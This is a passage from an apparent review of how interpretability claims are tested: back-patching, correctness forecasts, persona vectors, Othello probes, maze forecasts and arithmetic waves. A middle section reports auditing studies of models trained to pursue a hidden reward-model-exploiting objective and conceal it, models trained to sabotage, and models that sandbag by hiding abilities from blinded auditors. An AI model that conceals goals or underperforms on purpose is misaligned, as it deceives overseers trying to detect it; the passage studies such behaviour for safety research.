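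Two observations suggest that luck is not the whole explanation. First, LLaMA 2 13B had the lowest repair rate even though its 40 layers give 780 possible pairs, more than the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B, which had the highest rate. Second, the repairs at the last word of the question in LLaMA 2 13B mostly moved activations from upper layers to lower ones, where the most layers remain to finish the computation. If the repairs were only lucky disturbances, we would not expect them to be concentrated there.

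Back-patching activations from an unrelated question would be a better control, but the main results do not include it. Back-patching may also work simply because a second pass gives the model more computation, which might help with any hard question. Researchers could test this by back-patching on questions that take only one step. If it corrected just as many of those, the order of the steps would not explain the improvement.

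Biran and colleagues do not present back-patching as a practical method, since nobody knows in advance which layers to use for a given question. They expect letting the model write out its reasoning to work much better. The same mechanism explains why, because once "John Lennon" is part of the text, the model can look up his wife starting from the first layer. But people already knew that written reasoning helps, so this is a retrodiction.

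The same team made and tested the prediction, and published it together with the result. They derived the order of the steps without using any repaired answers, but chose the layers for each question by looking for ones that worked. Extra computation remains a plausible alternative explanation. The test covered six models from two families and measured whether their answers were correct, rather than relying on the descriptions that had suggested the mechanism.

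### Predicting which answers will be right

Users would benefit from knowing beforehand which answers will be wrong. A model's confidence helps predict this, but it becomes less reliable when the questions differ from those used to check it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a known mechanism gives better predictions. They reasoned that an answer is likely to be right if the model reaches it by the method that produced its earlier right answers.

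One of their five tasks asks whether an item costs between two amounts. A model can solve it by checking that the price is above the lower amount and below the upper one, and earlier research had found such a solution inside a language model. Suppose that the model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, has to decide whether an item for 8 lira costs between 5 and 10 lira, after the team has studied it only on prices in dollars. The forecast works as follows:

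1. Take the activations that represent "above the lower amount" from the lira question.
2. Put them into a dollar question that the model normally answers correctly, such as whether an item for $3 costs between $5 and $10.
3. See whether the answer changes from no to yes, as it should if the model had correctly judged the lira price to be above the lower amount.
4. Repeat this with other dollar questions.

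The forecast score is the share of the $k$ attempts that give the expected answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer}_i = \text{expected answer}_i\right]$$

The team compared these scores with the model's confidence and with probes trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They measured how often each method scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table below shows four of the ten changes they made to the questions. The "mechanism" probe uses only the activations that carry the steps of the known solution, while the ordinary probe uses those at the last token of the question.

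| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Mechanism probe | Swapping test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| "Mary and John" sentences, names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The swapping test was best for eight of the ten changes. Its advantage was much smaller or absent on questions like those the team had studied. On such questions from the multiple-choice exam, confidence scored 0.81 and the swapping test 0.79. The mechanism is therefore most useful where ordinary signals stop working, as expected if those signals partly reflect accidental features of familiar questions.

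The two kinds of probe help to show how much of the forecast comes from the mechanism, because both are purely correlational and differ only in the location they read. With names in another language, reading the right location raised the score from 0.61 to 0.81, and running the swaps raised it to nearly 1. In the other rows, the location made little or no difference. The swapping test may also have an advantage unrelated to the mechanism, because it averages over several runs of the model while the confidence score comes from one. A fairer comparison would have included a confidence score averaged over several versions of each question.

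The team also understood the mechanism better in some tasks than in others. For the price and name tasks, they knew the actual procedure. For the exam, which covers subjects from algebra to international law, they knew little more than that the model has to choose one of several options. The improvement over confidence was also small on the exam. Even in well-understood tasks, some early steps were poor predictors of mistakes, although changing them strongly affected the answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model carries out these steps correctly even when it later makes a mistake.

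There is no dated record of these forecasts. The Stanford team did not use the altered questions to locate the mechanism, but it chose alterations that noticeably lowered accuracy. Confidence and ordinary probes are strong alternative predictors, but they did worse in most cases. Other researchers had proposed the solutions to the tasks, and the Stanford team located them in this model and ran the tests. Most of the evidence comes from one model, but it covers varied tasks and kinds of alteration.

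### Forecasting what fine-tuning will do

The same approach can be applied to a model's character. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can unintentionally make a model more flattering or hostile. In 2025, a team led by Runjin Chen used directions called persona vectors to forecast such changes from the data. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the same method to 53 traits. Like the rhyme vectors of Maar and colleagues, a persona vector is the difference between two averages, one from responses a model wrote when instructed to show a trait and the other from responses it wrote when instructed not to.

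To forecast the effect of training, the researcher compares how far the responses in the training data and the model's own responses to the same prompts lie along this vector. If the training responses lie much further along the vector for flattery, the model should become more flattering after training on them.

The forecast rests partly on evidence that the direction influences behaviour, since adding the vector to a model's activations makes the model show the trait. The forecast also assumes that the direction keeps its meaning while training changes the weights. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this assumption for four traits. Vectors taken from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, still steered the finished chatbot after a great deal of further training.

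The remaining step, from data that lie along the direction to a model that moves along it, is a correlation. The calculation doesn't describe how training on the examples changes the weights. The forecast is therefore much less mechanistic than the one about "@@", which follows from what particular heads do. It is also less mechanistic than the swapping test, which at least checks the steps of a solution.

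The most important baseline is the prediction a careful reader would make from the training data alone. Someone who sees that a dataset is full of flattery can predict, without measuring any activations, that it will produce a flattering model. A language model could rate the dataset for flattery just as easily. The trait vector improves on this baseline only if it predicts changes that such ratings miss, such as a model becoming hostile after training on wrong answers to mathematics questions. A high correlation across datasets that openly display the trait would not show this. A vector for a different trait is another useful baseline, because bad traits may increase together. If the wrong vector predicts the change equally well, the forecast reflects only a general worsening.

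The forecasts are built without using the outcome of fine-tuning, since the persona vectors come from a model's responses to instructions. They can therefore be genuine predictions even without a dated record. Other groups have since extracted persona vectors for many more traits and from different models. Their results show that the vectors are easy to find and persist through training, but they don't test the forecasts about fine-tuning data.

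## Blind tests and forecasts written down beforehand

Almost all the predictions described so far first appeared in the same paper as their results, so readers can't see what the researchers expected before the experiment or how many other predictions they left out. Suppose an account is wrong, but each of its predictions has a 10% chance of coming true anyway. If a team tests ten independent predictions like this, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A paper that mentioned only the success would seem to report a risky prediction that came true.

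Some researchers publish expectations that failed. The Anthropic team, for example, reported that it had expected Haiku to improvise its rhymes and instead found that it planned them. But readers can't know how often others leave failed expectations out. A blind audit reduces this problem by having one team hide something in a model and another look for it without knowing what it is. Written forecasts reduce it by recording what people expect before they see the results.

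### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find out what it was. Three of the four succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

The objective relied on a common step in training chatbots, in which a separate network, called a reward model, scores the chatbot's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models have flaws, so a chatbot can learn to give answers that score well without being good. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers planted this tendency. They invented an Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they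 include chocolate and scoring answers lower when they advise seeing a doctor. They trained the model on documents about the study, then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. To win, an auditor had to find the motive that connected the odd behaviours, not just notice the behaviours themselves.

The result does not show how much interpretability helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes at this task "crucially relied on training data access", and the training data included documents that practically revealed the answer.

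Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Anthropic gave the task to AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). A single agent won 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings won 42%. Anthropic said that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. However, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model and failed with one trained on data that left out the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

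Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a new tool without this advantage. The tool uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic trained it only on general text. Without access to the audited model's training data, agents with this tool won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents with other tools won less than 3% of the time. This is the best evidence that interpretability can add something to questioning the model. But the describing network began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained information about the invented study, and the tool may have worked partly by drawing that information out of the copy. And when agents could search just the early training data, they found the documents almost immediately and the new tool gave them no benefit.

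The human auditors committed to their answers before they knew the truth, and the right answer did not depend on their judgement. However, their success could well be explained by reading the training data rather than by interpretability. Later audits used different tools and automated auditors, but they tested for the same planted objective, and most of the work came from Anthropic.

### Audits with many planted behaviours

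Testing a tool on one model can't show whether it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours included constant flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each set of four combined two ways to instil the behaviour with two ways to stop the model from confessing. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

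With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best addition raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. A second language model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Interpretability tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, the models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. The tools lowered the average by 3.8 percentage points on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training.

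The agent can also fail to use good evidence from a tool. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for regulation prompted it to ask about AI policy. For models that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder also showed relevant features, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

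Low scores may reflect a poor version of a tool or poor use of it, and newer versions have done much better. In the original benchmark, agents were less successful with a tool that steers a model towards honesty than with conversation alone. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved version found the behaviour in 83% to 91% of runs on the document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% for the original. The text-continuation method did about as well, scoring 83% to 87% on the same groups. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports 59% across the benchmark for a method that trains models to report what they have learned, compared with 44% for the best tool that works with activations.

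The "known" answers in a blind test also need checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a test with criteria registered beforehand. A model passed if it showed its supposed behaviour in more than half of its responses to relevant prompts, and clearly more often than the original model did. Of 13 models, 7 passed. These were smaller versions, not the models used for the main benchmark results. Still, if a model seldom shows a behaviour, failing to find it is weak evidence against an auditor.

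The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. The team adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, yet the quirk was far easier to find with interpretability tools in some models than in others. Quirks were often harder to find when the team had blended them into a model's ordinary training, and generally much harder still when the model had picked them up from another model's responses. The type of behaviour matters too. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which audits models with planted clinical biases, three interpretability tools all helped to reveal racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find.

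*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones, so that an auditor could not succeed by always reporting a problem. A human working with an AI agent classified all five correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss. The saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), some models did conceal their abilities, and a blinded team at the UK AI Security Institute could not reliably tell them from harmless ones.

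### Othello and the linear representation hypothesis

Researchers could also check their account of the network that learned Othello against a known answer, although nobody had planted anything in it. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs, so a square can change colour many times in a game.

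Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to continue lists of moves from 20 million random Othello games, without showing it the board or giving it the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To test whether it represented the board, they trained probes to label every square black, white or empty from its activations. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of activations, got at least 20.4% of squares wrong. A non-linear probe, which is a small neural network, reduced the error to 1.7%. The researchers concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

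This challenged the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in their activations. Steering and sparse autoencoders rely on something like it. Neel Nanda expected the hypothesis to hold here too. While examining individual neurons, Nanda noticed that some were active on every other move. The network predicts moves for both sides, so it might record whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is rather than the disc's colour.

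Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty". A linear probe then got 0.4% of them wrong. With colour labels, the lowest error rates in the same comparison were 25.0% for a linear probe and 1.3% for a non-linear one.

A short calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Let $t$ be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's, and let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it doesn't. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

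$$c = t\,m$$

Suppose the network stores $t$ and $m$ but not their product. A linear probe can compute only $a + bt + dm$. When $t$ and $m are both 1 or both −1, the colour is 1, and the probe's outputs in these two cases add up to $2a$, so $a$ would have to be 1. When $t$ and $m$ differ, the colour is −1, and the two outputs again add up to $2a$, so $a$ would have to be −1. Since $a$ can't be both, no linear probe can compute the colour in all four cases, but a small network can easily learn the product.

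One objection is that nothing could refute the hypothesis if researchers may relabel the data until a linear probe works. They could even pick any direction and call whatever it measures a feature.

The new labels left little room for such adjustment. The same rule applied to every square, with no numbers to tune, and it came from the behaviour of neurons, not from trying one set of labels after another. The rule also led to a further test. If the directions represent the board, adding the "mine" direction for one square should change which moves the network predicts as legal. Nanda and colleagues compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations unchanged. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, based on the non-linear probe, gave 0.12.

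Lakatos would have called this a progressive change, because the revised account predicted something new and the prediction came true. But the result supports the specific claim about Othello more than the general hypothesis, because nobody had said beforehand how many failed relabellings would count against linearity. If "mine" and "yours" had not worked, supporters could have kept trying other labels.

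The account also predicted that the complete board would appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves, since the network would need the board to work out which moves are legal. This prediction failed. From about the middle of the game, the moves often appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network also has a simpler method for nearly full boards, which is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Altering the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, so the network was still using it.

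No public record of the prediction predates the result. Nanda later heard that Chris Olah of Anthropic had predicted an underlying linear representation in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, who expected a non-linear one. Wattenberg co-wrote both papers, so he helped confirm the opposite of what he had reportedly expected. The colour probe's errors did not determine the new labels, and linear probes would not have been so accurate if the representation were truly non-linear. The 2023 study used the original network, but *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), by a separate team, reports the same linear pattern, even in a one-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to larger models such as LLaMA-2 and Mistral, but mainly tests whether they learn the board at all.

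### Forecasts about a maze

In 2023, before his team published its study of a network that steers a mouse through mazes, Alex Turner (TurnTrout online) invited readers to predict the results. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region, so the network could have learned to seek the cheese, the corner or both. Turner's team was interested in shard theory, which suggests that a trained agent may have several goals, active in different situations, instead of a single overall objective.

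Turner's *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* asked for probabilities on dozens of statements. Some were about behaviour, such as whether the mouse would be more likely to take cheese that was closer to its path, and others were about the inside of the network, such as whether a linear probe halfway through could locate the cheese. The team had already finished its first experiments, but its members had recorded their own predictions along the way. Turner gave hindsight bias as one reason for recording predictions. He also said that readers are seldom surprised when a published method works, because researchers are less likely to share failures, and he promised to publish whatever the outcome.

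Readers disagreed about whether the team could easily redirect the mouse to a range of places in at least 75% of mazes by editing a small share of the activations. One reader put the probability that this was impossible at 75%, and another put it at 7%. The team later reported that setting a single activation halfway through the network to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding place in the maze, though some places were harder to reach.

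It is unclear who was right, because "often" may or may not mean 75% of mazes. Forecasts are commonly scored by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, and lower scores are better. The first reader scores 0.56 and the second 0.005 if redirection counts as possible, or 0.06 and 0.86 if it counts as impossible.

Other statements were open to interpretation too. One was that something that steers the mouse's decisions would be stored in an "obviously interpretable" way. The second reader gave this a 99% probability if detecting the cheese in an early layer counted, and 15% if only the last step did. Two statements began "We will conclude that", so they were predictions about the team's judgement as well as about the network. The second reader told the team to conclude what it wanted and declined to give a number for either.

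The findings also changed. The team first named four properties of a maze that seemed to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner. In a follow-up with Turner, Peli found strong evidence for two of them and weak evidence for a third, and concluded that the fourth was a statistical artefact. A forecast that matched the original report would have been wrong about that fourth property.

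Even a clear result that surprised everyone would support shard theory only if it was more probable under shard theory than under its rivals. If readers gave a result a probability of 0.2 and its probability under the theory was also 0.2, the result would not support the theory, however surprised the readers were. Readers' forecasts can help estimate how probable a result is under rival accounts, but somebody still has to work out what the theory predicts.

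The forecasts were publicly recorded before the results were published, which is rare in this field. Readers could not have fitted them to unpublished results, although the first reader admitted discussing some of them with the team. No set of forecasts represented a specific rival to shard theory. The same team ran both the experiments and the follow-up, on one network.

### Measuring what the mechanism adds

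An auditor can succeed by naming a behaviour without knowing how the model produces it, and a forecaster can be right through experience or luck. To find out whether knowing the mechanism helps, researchers need to compare forecasts made with and without that knowledge. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Would this change your answer?* for behaviours that nobody had planted.

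The researchers collected unexpected responses to realistic prompts and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had inputs misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. The researchers then showed a separate AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. The right answers came from experiments, so they did not depend on anyone's explanation being correct.

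The forecaster did no better with a sparse autoencoder than with the conversation alone. Two other tools that describe activations in words, including the natural language autoencoder, did not help either. The result was the same for two audited models and three families of forecaster. The tools' output usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When the edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included an explicit causal link only 0.6% of the time.

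Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is why the same kinds of tools do better in audits. A planted behaviour often shows up as something foreign to the conversation, such as a secret word that is active although nobody has mentioned it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already, so the forecaster can see it without any tool but does not know which part of the prompt matters.

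They also examined four explanations that the natural language autoencoder had suggested in earlier work. They found that the language model Claude Opus could guess each one from a description of the behaviour. One of the four was that Claude plans its rhymes. Anthropic had published that idea in 2025, so Opus may have learned it from its training data.

The experiment excluded patching and steering, because intervening in the model comes close to running the experiment whose result the forecaster must predict. It also didn't test attribution graphs, which are meant to show what influenced what. The small ranking test in *Circuits Updates* suggests that information about these influences could help, since it improved predictions of which feature would matter, while descriptions of the features barely did. Nobody has yet reported whether it would also improve predictions across thousands of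 natural behaviours.

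## Mechanisms later looked for in other systems

Most of the tests so far used the network that had suggested the explanation, or one much like it. Researchers can also look for a mechanism in a system its discoverers never studied. These searches often involve different people, models, data and methods, so a success can rule out several kinds of error at once. For example, the network that adds by rotation had one layer and learned only addition modulo 113. Large language models learn from ordinary text, where sums don't wrap around, but researchers have found that they also represent numbers partly as positions on circles.

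The weakness of this design is that researchers know what they hope to find. If they expect waves, they will use a tool that breaks activations down into waves, and that tool always returns some. They may also stop at the first resemblance and miss whatever else the network does. A loose description of the mechanism makes a match even easier to find. For example, far more networks would fit the description "it represents numbers with circles" than "it adds 6 and 8 by rotating one angle by the other".

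### What counts as the same mechanism

The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so a match between two models has to rest on something else. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which a finding might carry over:

- The components have the same function.
- They develop at the same point in training.
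- They are at a similar depth in the network.
- They connect to the same kinds of other components.
- They have a similar geometric arrangement in the weights or activations.

Trott considers a shared function probably the only strict requirement, but thinks that the other similarities make a match more convincing.

Trott tested this on attention to the previous token in the Pythia models, using nine random seeds for each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Heads that attend to the previous token emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. A single curve fitted to all the runs accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. The layer where these heads formed was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. A claim about when these heads form would therefore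 have carried over between runs more reliably than a claim about their layer.

All these models learned from the same data, so they are about the easiest case for generalisation, as Trott acknowledges. The study also measured only where the heads attend, not what the model does with the result. More ambitious claims would need a representative sample of language models, but nobody knows what one would look like, because the available models reflect the research and commercial interests of the people who built them.

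### Waves in ordinary addition

A wave with a period of 10 has the same value at 8, 18 and 28, so it can record a number's last digit, and one with a period of 2 can record whether the number is odd or even. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to add numbers up to 260, then looked for such waves in it. The fine-tuned model got 99.7% of new sums right.

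Halfway through the model, its top prediction was often within 10 of the answer but seldom exactly right, and later layers refined it. The scores these layers gave to possible answers contained slow waves, which raise the scores of numbers of about the right size, and strong fast waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The fast waves help because slow ones hardly distinguish neighbouring numbers. If a wave with a period of 520 peaks at 108 with a height of 1, its height at 109 is still 0.9999. With the same peak, a wave with a period of 10 falls to 0.81 at 109, and one with a period of 2 falls to −1.

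To test whether the model uses these waves, the team filtered them out of the outputs of the MLPs, the attention heads or both. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Waves removed | From MLPs | From attention heads | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (periods above about 10) | 36% | 99% | 6% |
| Fast (periods up to about 10) | 98% | 78% | 27% |

The mistakes also matched the proposed roles. Without slow waves in the MLPs, answers were wrong by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. Without fast waves in the attention heads, answers were wrong by less than 6. General damage to the model would not explain this difference.

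The same network trained on addition from random weights had none of the fast waves and reached 94.4% accuracy. A smaller GPT-2 model trained from random weights reached 54%, but it reached 100% when the team gave it the number embeddings of a model trained on text. This shows that a model learns something useful for addition from text, though the waves may not be the only cause, because the embeddings also contain other information.

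Zhou and colleagues also tested models whose activations they could not inspect. All the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10, as were 87% of those of Google's PaLM-2. A model would make such errors if it got the last digit from fast waves and then misjudged the size of the answer. But any method that handles digits separately, including the one children learn at school, could produce the same errors, so they are weak evidence about the mechanism.

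Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models that had received no extra training in arithmetic: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took the idea of rotation directly from the work on modular addition. They proposed that the models represent a number $a$ as

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

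with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ places these nine values in the model's activations. The first value grows steadily and the others go round in circles, which together make a spiral.

They tested the formula with activation patching. They ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the activations at the first number with those from another sum, and measured how much the score of the other sum's answer rose. At the most effective layer, the real activations raised it by 8.34 on average. Activations calculated from the spiral raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. Those calculated from a polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09, so a smooth number line is a much poorer description. The spiral still worked for numbers left out of the fit, but it had no effect when they fitted it to the numbers in a scrambled order.

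The spiral worked less well on other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it had 66% of the effect of the real activations, less than a general-purpose summary of the same size did. The models' representations of numbers therefore seem to have further structure that isn't needed for addition.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads copy the two spirals to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the spiral for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. When they replaced the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons with fitted waves, the model performed about 75% as well as with the real inputs. But they could not isolate the step that would combine sines and cosines, so they did not confirm that the model rotates one number by the other. Finding circles doesn't show which method a model uses, because other researchers had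 already found one-layer networks that use circles for modular addition but combine them by a different method, called the Pizza algorithm.

When GPT-J's answer was a wrong number, it was off by exactly 10 in 74% of cases. One possible explanation was that the model fails to carry. If so, answers that are 10 too low should be especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they were not. More likely, the later layers decode a correct spiral incorrectly, since the final scores often repeat with a period of 10, which gives high scores to numbers 10 away from the answer.

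### Waves that come from the data

The patterns are less informative than they first appeared. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in much simpler systems that assign a list of numbers to each word, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. Such a count can't add, and its waves probably reflect people's preference for round numbers.

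Fu and colleagues proved that a strong wave with a period of 10 does not guarantee that a linear probe can recover a number's last digit. Suppose, for example, that a network stores each number as its last digit plus three times its tens digit. The stored values contain a wave with a period of 10, but 7 and 14 are both stored as 7, so no probe can tell their last digits apart. Fu and colleagues also tested linear probes on trained networks, using a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect recovery. The probes scored 85 on a transformer but close to zero on an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM had an even stronger wave with a period of 10.

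Four of the five people who wrote this study had also worked on the 2024 one, so they were partly correcting how researchers interpreted their own earlier evidence. The criticism does not undermine the filtering and patching results, because changing the waves in those experiments changed the answers.

Fu and colleagues also trained networks on long additions written in different number bases. Base 10 produced usable waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and base 15 produced periods of 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, which isn't a product of smaller coprime numbers, the waves had arbitrary periods and the probes failed. So the periods in language models seem to come from the way we write numbers. When every number was a single token, the result varied with the random initialization and the training method, which may be why GPT-2-XL developed no fast waves when it learned addition from scratch.

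### Rough size and remembered digits

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined the same ability in individual neurons of four models, including Llama3-8B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the inputs or the result, and their small contributions add up to make 158 the most likely answer. The team matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple rules of this kind. They called this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics" and argued that waves are only part of the mechanism.

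Claude 3.5 Haiku also seems to add two numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its exact last digit. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5, like an entry in a memorised table. Other features estimate the sum. For 36 + 59, a last digit of 5 and an estimate in the nineties are enough to give 95.

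These descriptions overlap. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 8 implements a rule of thumb, but its activity is also a wave with a period of 10. A neuron that responds to a range of answers plays much the same role as the slow waves. The tools may exaggerate the difference, because a transcoder that penalises many active features will tend to represent a circle as separate points. Researchers still disagree about whether the model uses one procedure for all pairs of digits or has learned each pair separately. A model could do some of both, because the spiral does not fully explain the behaviour.

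### Adding months

Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and only then converting 14 into February, as Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They had considered it natural to expect addition modulo 12, because months wrap around after December and language models represent them in a circle. The wrapping should also make calendar questions better suited to the small network's method than ordinary sums are.

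The model adds the numbers with the same waves that it uses for ordinary sums. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* illustrates this with 6 + 8. A wave with a period of 5 gives the remainder after division by 5, so 6 and 8 become 1 and 3, which add up to 4. A wave with a period of 10 also gives 4. Both results fit 4, 14 or 24, and waves with longer periods distinguish between these.

To test this account, the team copied activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". Activations copied from a question about months into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14. The model also distinguished sums of 3 and 15 at this stage, although both lead to March and a calculation modulo 12 would already have merged them. On some questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the copied activations still gave the right sum, 30.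 The mistake came later, when the model converted the sum into a month.

The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons lowered it only to 86%. Directions found with ordinary sums could also steer answers about months, weekdays and hours, though the team had to amplify the waves to ten times their natural strength. Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models use the same mechanism.

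No one recorded a dated prediction that the small network's waves would appear in language models. The account of the small network used no results from language models, but the researchers who looked for the waves there chose the periods in their formula after seeing them in the activations. A number line predicts the patching results much less well, but a mixture of digit rules predicts many of the same patterns. Several teams ran the tests with different models and methods, although Kantamneni and Tegmark thank Neel Nanda, who worked out the original mechanism, for suggestions. The tests on large models mostly involve numbers that fit in a single token, and longer sums may depend on additional mechanisms. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a model of ten-digit addition in which most errors are off by one because noise disturbs a carry.

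### Pulling features out of superposition

Elhage and colleagues (2022) used a toy model to show that superposition can occur in a small artificial network. If language models use it too, a layer should contain more features than neurons, with only a few features active at once. They suggested looking for such features with methods like the sparse autoencoder. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in its MLP. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

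The autoencoder rewrites the neurons' activations $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. After training on 8 billion sets of activations, the version that the team studied most closely had 4,096 features, which were much easier to interpret than the neurons.

That number doesn't measure how many features the network has, because the researchers choose the size of the autoencoder. Other versions had between 512 and 131,072 features. The team took no position on whether networks are made of features or features are just a convenient description.

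The mixed neurons do not prove superposition either, as Bricken and colleagues argued with a simple example. Suppose a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and must handle four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron responds to only one situation, the network predicts perfectly there and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron responds to two situations, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training will therefore favour a neuron with two unrelated meanings, even though there is no superposition, because a single neuron has no overlapping directions.

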